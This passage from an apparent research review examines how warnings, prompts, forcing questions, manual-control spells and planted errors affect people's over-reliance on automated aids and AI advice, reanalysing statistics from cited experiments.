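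The first experiment used mild wording. One group read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and the other read that they were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The wording made no significant difference to how many masses people missed or how many false alarms they made. With either message, people missed the most masses when a box marked the wrong place. The warning included no explanation of incorrect use, so people had no obvious way to act on it.

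In the second experiment, participants given the message about costs read that the boxes were often wrong and that people relied on them instead of searching properly. The message ended "Please IGNORE the CAD (computer-aided detection) cues and DO NOT use them". Participants given the message about benefits were told to use the boxes. When a box was in the wrong place, participants told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than those told to use them. When a box correctly marked a cancer, the two groups missed about the same number.

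When the boxes were wrong, people given the strong warning missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. In signal detection terms, they were more sensitive to whether a cancer was present, and their threshold for reporting one did not differ. If the warning had only made them more reluctant to report cancers, they would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. The evidence for higher sensitivity is strong, but Kunar and Watson's Bayesian analysis shows that the evidence for the drop in each kind of error separately is weak.

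Correct boxes still helped people who were trying to ignore them, and wrong boxes still misled them to some extent, probably because a red box is hard not to see. Kunar and Watson expected a warning to make people search images more thoroughly, but the response times don't suggest that it did. People told to ignore the boxes took an average of 1.6 seconds per image, and those told to use them took 1.7.

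Both groups received instructions about the boxes, so the difference between them could come from the warning, the encouragement, or both. If the encouragement made people rely on the boxes more, an organisation could get part of the benefit by not overselling its tool. That would be easier than buying a detection system and telling radiologists to ignore it.

The boxes marked 60% of the cancers, which is within the range that Kunar and Watson cite for real detection systems. Other boxes marked healthy tissue, so in the second experiment 60 of the 105 boxes, or 57%, surrounded a cancer. For the third experiment, Kunar and Watson reduced the share of images with a cancer from 50% to 10%, which is closer to real screening though still far above it. Only 60 of the 305 boxes, or 20%, then surrounded a cancer. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, which lead to unnecessary recalls in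 screening, and correct boxes were still useful. But with cancers this rare, the warning no longer reduced the number of missed cancers, the error that screening exists to prevent.

### How the AI words its advice

An organisation can also change the wording of each recommendation without changing the instructions. Attribute framing means describing the same feature in a positive or a negative way. For example, people tend to rate a basketball player more highly after reading the percentage of shots made than after reading the percentage missed. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) tested whether this happens with an AI's advice about job candidates.

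After five practice cases, the 749 participants decided whether to invite each of ten candidates to an interview. They saw each candidate's grades and work experience, along with an AI model's prediction. One group saw the predicted chance that the candidate would succeed, such as 82%, another saw the chance of failure, 18%, and a third saw both. Participants who saw only the chance of success agreed with the AI 1.2 percentage points more often than those who saw both, and participants who saw only the chance of failure agreed 1.0 point less often. Neither difference was statistically significant.

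About half of the participants failed at least one of two simple attention checks, which makes any effect harder to detect, but the result was the same among those who passed both. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the grades and work experience drew attention away from the wording of the prediction, since earlier studies that found framing effects gave people little other information. This is plausible, and if it is right, wording would matter more on a screen that shows only the AI's output.

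However, the measure of agreement may have hidden an effect. People counted as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate whose predicted chance of success was at least 50%, or turned down one whose chance was lower. If the positive wording made people more willing to invite everybody, they would agree with the AI more often about strong candidates and less often about weak ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Counting invitations would show whether this happened. Agreement also doesn't measure over-reliance, because it combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

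Studies of older decision aids have also had mixed results. Sánchez Olszewski describes one in which presenting a choice as a possible gain rather than a possible loss did not change how much people relied on a computer's recommendation. In another, the wording of an automated report affected Mexican participants' intentions to investigate possible fraud, but not those of American participants.

People who passed both attention checks agreed with the AI about 4 points less often when it was called Maya and had a photograph of a woman than when it was called "AI". The difference was not significant in the full sample, but making an assistant seem human might increase scepticism in some settings.

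Designers can also vary how much detail a recommendation gives. Half of Kupfer's participants saw one overall score for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score left the first screen sooner, after 106 seconds rather than 181 for the first job. Both groups checked the applicants' pages about as much and made about equally good choices.

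Having the AI express doubt is more promising than changing "success" to "failure", because it gives the reader new information. Welzel and Vincent describe another study by Kim and others in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI used phrases like "I'm not sure, but...". The effect depended on the exact phrasing, and it should also depend on when the AI hedges. Hedging mainly on wrong answers would show readers where a check is most likely to find an error, which they couldn't tell if the AI hedged on every answer.

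Instead of stating that an argument fails because it generalises from a single case, an AI could ask whether one case is enough to support the conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it gave causal explanations. A question leaves the last step of reasoning to the reader, who then has to look at the argument as well as the AI's verdict.

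That should help most when readers already have all the information they need, as when they judge whether a conclusion follows. A worker who doesn't know the accounting rules can't answer a question about them any better than they could judge a statement. *Questions* (2025) extends the approach with a taxonomy of questions for a "reflection machine", which would prompt decision-makers to examine their reasoning. The taxonomy can help people design such a machine, but it doesn't show whether the questions would reduce over-reliance.

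### Asking for errors instead of approval

Beck and colleagues changed the work that followed an answer, Kupfer's and Kunar's groups gave participants different instructions before the same task, and Danry changed the form of the AI's explanation. None of these experiments compared asking people to confirm an output with asking them to find what is wrong with it, so the effect of the question itself has to be inferred.

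Asking "What is wrong with this figure?" implies that something is wrong. A reviewer who accepts this will expect more errors and reject outputs on weaker evidence. Of the two imaginary reviewers with equal sensitivity, the one with the lower threshold for rejection caught 18 more of the 100 errors but also rejected 29 more of the 900 right outputs. If the new question only lowers the threshold, an organisation can expect a similar trade-off, and should use the question only when missed errors do enough harm to justify rejecting more right outputs.

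The question might also raise sensitivity by changing what people look at. Someone asked to confirm a figure can stop at the first matching number, while someone asked to find an error has a reason to go on and compare the year, the scope and the rules. If a list may be incomplete, "What is missing?" directs people to look for omissions, while "Is this correct?" does not. Such a gain is conceivable because, in Kunar and Watson's second experiment, a few sentences of instruction were enough to make the two groups differ in sensitivity when the boxes were wrong. But those instructions called for ignoring the aid altogether, a much larger change than rewording a question.

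The new question could also backfire, because reporting an error usually means pointing to it or describing it, while "nothing is wrong" takes one click. The same imbalance made Beck's workers reject fewer figures, and it could cancel out the benefit of a more suspicious question. A fair test would vary the wording separately from the work each answer requires, and use the same outputs in every group. It would also report both the wrong outputs accepted and the right ones rejected, because people who are made suspicious of everything will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs.

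## Whether prompts to scan or verify work

People who read a warning before starting work may no longer be thinking about it when an error occurs an hour later. A scanning prompt appears while they are judging the output. Prompts differ in their instructions and timing.

On the emissions screen, the vaguest prompt would be "Please verify", which leaves the worker to decide what verifying involves. "Check the year and the scope" tells the worker where to look. If the prompt is "Which of the company's sites does this figure cover?", the worker can answer only by reading the table and its notes. A specific prompt helps people who don't know how to check, but only if the designer has guessed correctly where the errors are. A worker who checks the year as told may overlook a wrong unit.

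A prompt can accompany every output, appear at random moments, or appear only when an error is likely, for example because the AI's confidence is low. A prompt that accompanies every output doesn't help people identify which one is wrong, and they can learn to ignore it. Random prompts are harder to ignore, but they can appear while the AI is showing nothing. A prompt that appears only when an error is likely is the most informative, but people may assume nothing is wrong when it doesn't appear.

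### "Verify" on a flight display

Skitka tested a general prompt in the follow-up experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, for a total of 96 crews. Every crew had the monitoring aid from the first experiment. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

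Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. All crews were told that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. Crews with normal training were told that they could check directives against the instruments, while a second group was told that they had to check. A third group was told that they had to check and was also taught about omission errors, commission errors and how to prevent both.

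| Training | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| "You must verify", with both kinds of error explained | 2.59 |

Neither the "Verify" prompt nor having a co-pilot significantly affected either kind of error. Skitka found that crews who had learned about the errors made fewer commission errors than the other two groups, but nothing in the experiment significantly changed the number of omission errors.

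A conference abstract about this research states that training reduced omission errors, which appears to be a slip. The averages above come from the report to NASA, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also state in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The experiment was too small to show that the prompt was useless. It compared 48 crews with 48, and the number of commission errors varied widely between crews, with a standard deviation of 1.88. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true difference would have to be about

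2.8 × 1.88 × √(2/48) ≈ 1.1 errors.

That is a third of the average, so the experiment could easily have missed a prompt that prevented one commission error in ten.

The evidence for training is also weaker than the report suggests. Skitka gives an *F* statistic of 12.80, which compares the variation between the training groups with the variation within them. The published averages and standard deviations give an *F* of only about 3.8, assuming 32 crews in each group. That result is still significant at the usual 5% level, as is the difference between the third group and the group with normal training. But the difference of 0.72 between the third group and the "must verify" group is no longer significant. Only that difference isolates the benefit of explaining the errors, because both groups were ordered to verify.

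The word "verify" appeared only in the aid's directives, so participants got no prompt when the aid missed an event. An experiment with this design therefore could not show that the prompt directly prevents omission errors, however many people took part. The prompt might even encourage people to wait for the aid, because it ties checking to the aid's messages.

The training did cover omission errors, since it advised the third group to watch the instruments even when the aid showed nothing. It may have failed because watching takes a lot of attention, and knowing about the errors doesn't free any. Verifying a directive is brief and has a clear start, whereas watching the gauges and the map lasts the whole flight and competes with tracking the target.

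### Disclaimers and highlighted passages

Many chatbots display a similar general prompt reminding people that the AI can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with two other designs. The 400 online participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and then answered again.

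One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. A third saw it with highlighting on the words the model was least certain about. The fourth received guidance that implied an answer but left them to work out the last step.

The designs reduced over-reliance, but mostly because people followed less advice overall, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on themselves when it was wrong, and only on the LSAT questions. That result comes from two questions, so it may not extend to other logic problems. The implied answer led people to trust their own correct answers more often, but they took much longer. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting advice than after choosing well, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not show which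 decisions need a second look.

Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, even though it was the only one of the three designs that showed people where to look. It marks uncertainty about individual words, not about whether a claim is true. A model might give "large" and "big" similar probabilities in a true sentence, then give a false date a high probability. Bo and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting reduced over-reliance when people were searching for information. In a search task, a reader can look up a highlighted fact, but a bad argument can consist entirely of high-probability words and so have nothing highlighted.

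People may also stop noticing a disclaimer that is always there. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring parts of a screen that usually hold routine notices. Participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced their view of AI-generated information. The average was 3.11 among people who saw a banner at the top and 3.12 among people who saw no disclaimer. These ratings are weak evidence, because a disclaimer can't have influenced people who never saw one. One participant felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. This could happen on real products too, but the study collected opinions and did not test whether anyone caught more errors.

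Experiments on warnings are hard to compare because they measure different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments that measured error detection, acceptance of wrong predictions, the accuracy of people's beliefs, or their willingness to share misinformation. A warning might make people less willing to share any AI-written text, true or false, without helping them tell the two apart. One of the listed experiments warned people about the kinds of cases in which the AI tends to fail. Unlike a general disclaimer, this could help people decide where to focus their effort.

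### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. For example, an interface can block the "accept" button until the user answers a question, which they can't ignore as they could a disclaimer. Other forms delay the AI's answer or have people decide before they see it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements.

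*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Cognitive forcing is in the first group, while highlighting and stated confidence are in the second. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people rarely analyse each recommendation but form general rules about when to follow the AI. Their forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the most effective designs.

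Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on a newer kind of output, the plan that an AI system shows before or alongside its work. They asked 214 people in the UK and the US to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the matching drafts followed the faulty plans.

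After a first look, each person answered the questions for their group and then gave written feedback on the output.

- The assumptions group picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in choosing it.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both sets of questions.
- A control group just clicked "Proceed".

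Over-reliance, measured as the share of faulty outputs for which the feedback missed the error, was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference was significant. Ghosh and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. Under-reliance was also lowest in the assumptions group, and highest in the control group, but none of these differences was significant. If the pattern is real, the assumptions question helped people recognise errors and did not just make them reject more outputs.

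According to the abstract, the assumptions question reduced over-reliance, but neither the assumptions group nor the what-if group differed significantly from the control group. Some of the difference between the two groups could therefore come from the what-if question increasing over-reliance.

In an appendix that estimates accuracy after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group ranks last, although it ranks first in the main text. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, since subtracting each estimate from 100% restores the order in the main text.

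| Questions | Adjusted accuracy as published | Subtracted from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

The task effects are reversed in the same way. The main text reports that people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, while the appendix reports that they were more accurate on them. Even with the reversal corrected, the appendix gives two conflicting results for the assumptions group against the control group, one highly significant (*p* = 0.002) and one far from significant (*p* = 0.33). The experiment supports choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question, but it doesn't show whether either is better than "Proceed".

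Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. Five had concentrated on the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. The questions led people back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking, and the assumptions question led them to a step that relied on information the AI did not have.

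All the planted errors were in the plans, where the questions directed people's attention. An AI agent can also carry out a sound plan badly, and questions about the plan would then draw attention away from the error. Asking about the steps in a plan also might not reveal a missing step.

People were poor judges of which questions worked. They rated the two sets together as more helpful than either set alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

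### Arguments for both answers

An AI can also supply the counterarguments that forcing questions leave people to produce. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 online workers, who each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The workers gave a first answer, questioned a language model about the topic, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each worker's four questions correctly.

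Half the workers also read the AI's arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. They got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others. But they did not improve significantly more than the others between their first and final answers, and neither group beat the 75% that the model scored alone.

Workers who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions that the model had got wrong, although the averages don't show this. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions the model had got right. This looks like better detection, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The arguments also made people more hesitant in general. Starting from an even split between the answers, the average worker would move to about 74% confidence in the model's choice after reading the arguments, compared with 83%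 without them. The extra caution made the stated probabilities less accurate overall, since the model was usually right.

Across both groups, workers answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, an over-reliance rate of about 63%. Some of the 72 were not real catches. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the worker got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both.

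These successes depended partly on the workers using an older model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which contradicted itself often enough for an attentive person to notice. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes, and stays consistent when it is wrong, would leave people fewer signs of error to notice.

### Lists of things to look up

Recchia and colleagues removed some of these limits in their second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics, with about 20 minutes to research each question online. Everyone first saw an answer with reasoning from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The two answers to a Lojban translation question differed over two verbs, one for weeping and one for screaming, and the list began with the exact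 meaning of both.

The lists did not help. Freelancers with the lists answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without them answered 74%. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, people could earn $15 for each correct answer and no longer had to use the full 20 minutes, and the difference disappeared.

The lists made people more doubtful of GPT-4's answers only when those answers were right. People with a list moved towards right answers less than people without one, but both groups moved towards wrong answers equally, so the lists did not improve detection. A likely reason is the quality of the lists, because experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A newer model might write better lists, but a model that has misunderstood a question may also misjudge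 what someone should look up to expose the mistake.

Looking things up was no better at exposing errors. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer afterwards, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion. For example, confirming that a translation has the right tense and subject does not show that the verb is right.

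At 20 minutes a question, each freelancer spent about 16 hours on research and ended up no more accurate than someone who accepted all 48 answers unread. Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign this group at random, and ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer makes skilled searchers less accurate. The result does suggest that someone who searched well could answer most of the questions.

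### Choosing the moment

If constant prompts fade into the background, showing them only when an error is likely seems an obvious improvement. The danger is that people will relax whenever no prompt appears. Suppose people catch a share *b* of errors without any prompts. With selective prompts, they catch a share *h* of the errors that come with a prompt and a share *u* of those that don't. If *f* is the share of errors that trigger a prompt, the prompts help overall when

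*f* × *h* + (1 − *f*) × *u* > *b*.

The red circles in Moher and colleagues' search task worked like such prompts. With the rates from the group whose circles were usually right (*b* = 63%, *h* = 89% and *u* = 42%), selective prompts have to cover more than 45% of errors to help. The true threshold may be lower, because people who learn that the prompts miss many errors will probably relax less. But prompts triggered by an AI's confidence are least useful for the errors that matter most here, which are the ones it makes confidently.

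The AI's output can't trigger a prompt to check for omission errors. A timer could instead bring up a checklist or a fixed scan order, such as "read the four gauges, then the map". Its value depends on how long a problem stays visible. The gauges in Skitka's experiment stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so someone who looked at them only when prompted, once a minute, would catch about one event in six. Catching them all would take a prompt every ten seconds. A row missing from an emissions table, by contrast, stays missing, so a single prompt to compare the table with the original report could be enough.

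A scan order also has to make people take in what they see. Most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis on Manzey's life-support system had already opened every reading a checklist would have named. Having people type in each value would show whether they had read it, but would add work to every check, including the great majority in which they find nothing wrong.

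## Whether periodic reorientation restores attention

Reorientation interrupts monitoring and returns the person to active work, whereas a prompt is a request for one check. The interruption might be ten minutes of doing the task unaided, a rest, or a planted error. This approach assumes that the person monitored well at first and has since drifted. Either time or a run of successes can cause the drift, and an interruption that reverses the effect of one may not reverse the effect of the other.

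### Time on watch and runs of success

People notice fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, measured it in the 1940s with a clock hand that moved in small steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. People missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. They had no automated aid to rely on, so watching for a long time was enough to cause the decline.

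Complacency comes from what a person has learned about the system. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining a system's work at first, then deciding to "offload this" once it was clearly doing a good job. A rest might relieve tiredness, but it would not change this user's opinion of the AI.

Experiments on cockpit automation help separate the two causes. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, collected several of them for the US Navy. Participants in a simple flight simulation did a tracking task, managed the fuel and checked the engine gauges for malfunctions. When they monitored the gauges themselves, they detected over 75% of malfunctions. When they only had to back up an automated monitor, they detected about 32% of the malfunctions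 it missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots showed a smaller drop, from about 70% to about 55%.

Tiredness can't explain most of this drop. In a later experiment, people who had spent 40 minutes with the automation detected far more malfunctions as soon as they had to watch the gauges themselves again. A run of success isn't the whole explanation either, because even an aid that fails often can apparently make people complacent if it fails at a steady rate. In another of the Navy experiments, people missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, whether the constant level was high or low.

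### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran the classic test of reorientation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants flew the simulation for three 30-minute sessions while automation watched the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group watched the gauges themselves for ten minutes, then handed the task back to the automation. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had so far fallen below a set standard did the same. For everyone else, the automation watched the gauges throughout.

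Morrison's collection gives detection rates for an experiment by the same researchers with the same design and 18 participants.

| Share of automation failures detected | First 40 minutes | Ten minutes after the manual spell |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a manual spell | about 35% | about 60% |
| Automation throughout | about 35% | about 30% |

After a period of checking the gauges manually, people regained about two thirds of the performance they had lost by handing them over. That gain then shrank over the remaining half hour, roughly as fast as performance had first declined. Another group took over the gauges twice, 30 minutes apart, and detected more failures over the whole period after the first manual session than before it. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual session.

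The two ways of choosing who took over worked about equally well, which is unsurprising because most people in the second group probably had to take over anyway. In one account of the experiment, they had to take over if they detected fewer than 57% of failures, and the average participant detected 35%.

It is less clear why the manual spell helped. It gave people practice at reading the gauges, but it also broke up a monotonous watch, and no group rested for ten minutes instead for comparison. It may also have led people to expect more malfunctions, because they had to catch all of them rather than only the ones the automation missed. People who expect more malfunctions have reason to report one on weaker evidence, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Detection rates alone can't show whether people became better at detecting malfunctions or just readier to report them.

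Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the gain. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) gave four groups a period of manual control midway and compared them with a control group. This had no significant effect. With 60 people in five groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the original experiment was even smaller.

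Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tried shorter and more frequent spells of manual control with 54 students. Half of them took over for five minutes after roughly every 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions during the manual spells, but the improvement disappeared when automation resumed. Perhaps five minutes is too short to have a lasting effect, or the original gain was partly luck. Jones did not compare spells of different lengths, so the experiment can't show whether five minutes was too short.

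### Programmers checking a coding agent

Watching gauges is more like supervising an autopilot than reviewing AI-written work. Dissanayake and colleagues studied review directly by asking 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote each function straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting a function, they had to run automatic checks and get a pass, but they knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

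Each participant had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and came with a comment exposing the problem. The order varied between participants but stayed the same across each participant's two rounds. Between rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had actually done.

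In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The other 43 checks broke down at different points.

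| How far the check got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In most of these cases, participants made some effort to check, but few worked out what might be wrong before testing it. The five cases of misread results resemble those of the students on Manzey's life-support system who opened the right reading and still followed the aid.

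Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unresolved. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they did not, so a low rating would seldom have helped identify a missed defect. Thoroughness ratings were more informative. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But they gave this rating afterwards, so finding and fixing the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

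Time spent on a task is also weak evidence of careful checking, for the same reason. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the defect.

The smart glasses and watch that participants wore gave no usable signal of fading attention that could trigger reorientation. Across all the tasks, people's gaze settled on fewer spots per minute when they resolved a defect than when they missed it, but among the 16 participants with one success and one miss, it settled on more. Heart and breathing measures did not differ between successes and misses.

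Programming skill mattered more, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest. An interruption that restores attention will not help a reviewer who cannot recognise the defect.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

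If a visible failure prompts people to check, they should catch more silent defects after one. Overall, participants did about the same, resolving 39% of silent defects that came before the visible defect in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. The repeated order weakens this comparison, because everyone had already met a visible defect in the first round before starting the second, so half of the "before" tasks also came after one.

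Dissanayake and colleagues then split the tasks that came after a visible defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately afterwards, but 1 of 11 when they did one correct task in between. The researchers describe this as suggestive evidence that a failure makes people alert only briefly and that a single success can undo the effect.

The published counts of resolved defects, 12 of 24 and 1 of 11, total 13 of 35, but the overall figure of 40% implies 14. Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven, gives *p* = 0.027 for the published counts. The paper reports 0.023, the result for 13 of 24 against 1 of 11. The first count is therefore probably one too low, and correcting it would slightly strengthen the finding.

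The finding is still fragile. The 11 tasks came from only six people. If those people had resolved one more defect, the same test would give a *p* of about 0.07, even with the corrected count. A result of 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 41%. The silent defects also varied in difficulty, with participants resolving 8% of them on one task and 75% on another. The difference between the groups remained significant after adjusting for difficulty, but having so few cases limits what the adjustment can correct. The tasks after a gap also always came last in their round, when people may have been more rushed.

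Fading attention doesn't fully explain the drop to 9%. If the effect of a visible failure had worn off, people should have returned to about 39%, the rate for silent defects with no visible failure earlier in the round. Either the low figure is partly chance, or the correct task left people less careful than if they had never seen a failure.

The effect lasted much longer in Manzey's life-support experiment, where students who had seen an early failure still checked thoroughly after 20 correct diagnoses. The kind of failure may explain the difference. In the programming study, the automatic checks flagged the visible defect. This showed that the agent could be wrong, but also that the checks worked, so participants may have become more willing to trust code that passed. If so, an organisation should show its reviewers errors that the usual safeguards missed.

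The change between rounds fits this idea. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, they resolved 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), compared with 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round. They went beyond the compulsory checks about equally often in both rounds, on about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first and 91% in the second. But their checks were more relevant in the second round, and they misread 1 of the 20 results that exposed a defect, compared with 4 of 15 in the first.

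Practice could also have produced this improvement, because by then every participant had done three tasks as well as seen their results. Adding a group that started the second round without seeing its results would separate the two explanations. One participant credited the results, saying that an unexpected failure suggested there "might be a trap" and led to more thorough checking. That suspicion was well founded in a study where a third of the functions contained a silent defect. On a real project with few defects, the same suspicion would take more time per defect found and might lead people to change correct code. The researchers' measure of success covers only planted defects, so it can't show how often participants changed correct code.

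### Errors that outlast the AI

A period of unaided work restores independent judgement only if the person is still capable of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors once they worked without it.

Participants decided whether simulated tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. For half the participants, more dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells did. The AI gave correct advice on clear samples but was always wrong on samples where the two colours were split 40 to 60. People working alone misclassified only about 6% of these 40 to 60 samples.

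In one experiment with 199 people, half worked with the AI for 60 samples, and then everyone worked without it for 25. In another, 197 people each worked on 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it.

| Share of 40/60 samples misclassified | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
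| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was removed, people who had worked with it still made more errors on these samples than people who had not. In Experiment 3 their error rate barely fell. They also more often classified new samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the direction of the AI's mistakes. They seem to have shifted their boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" and kept using it without the AI. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may need time to return to careful, effortful judgement, which would explain the partial recovery in Experiment 2.

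Working alone beforehand did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. In Experiment 3, people who did this misclassified 7% of the difficult samples on their own, then 37% once the AI began to advise them, the same rate as people who had the AI from the start. Across both groups, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing mistakes did not stop people from following it.

These experiments don't directly contradict the classic test, because no participant worked with the AI, then alone, and then with the AI again. The errors also differed. People who miss an engine malfunction still know what a malfunction looks like, but people who use an AI that repeatedly mislabels the same kind of case can learn the wrong rule from it. Working alone then only gives them practice at applying that rule. They need feedback from a source that doesn't share the AI's bias, such as a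 case that experts have already settled.

### Failures in training, rests and planted errors

Trainers can supply such feedback before monitoring begins. Bahner, Manzey and a colleague exposed students to rare failures of the life-support aid during training. This made the students check its diagnoses more thoroughly later, though they could still follow a wrong one. Like the early failure in Manzey's later experiment, the exposure taught people something specific about the aid while they were still learning how to check it. But a working reviewer may then go months without seeing another failure, and the lesson may fade.

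Rest breaks help with tiredness. Mackworth found that people could keep up their performance by alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour off. This schedule is useful for someone who has to watch a stream, but it doubles the number of people needed to cover a shift. A break is also unlikely to make a reviewer start checking again if they stopped because the last 200 outputs were right, since it gives them no new information about the system.

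Planted errors give people new information while they work. Airport security uses software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. The screener gets immediate feedback, and targets become less rare. Wolfe and colleagues, whose experiments established the low-prevalence effect, found support for a similar approach. After short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback, people kept a better threshold while searching for rare targets with little feedback.

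Planted errors also let an organisation estimate over-reliance, because it knows which outputs contain them. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20, their over-reliance rate for that kind of error is about 40%, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate. The rate may not apply to other kinds of error. In the programming study, the success rate was 75% for the easiest defect and only 8% for the hardest. If the planted errors are all of one obvious type, reviewers may learn to find only the planted errors.

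### What a schedule would cost

Taking over from an automated system has a cost, because the system stops helping while the person works. If the automation misses a share *p* of malfunctions and the person catches a share *D* of those, then

malfunctions detected with automation = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *D*.

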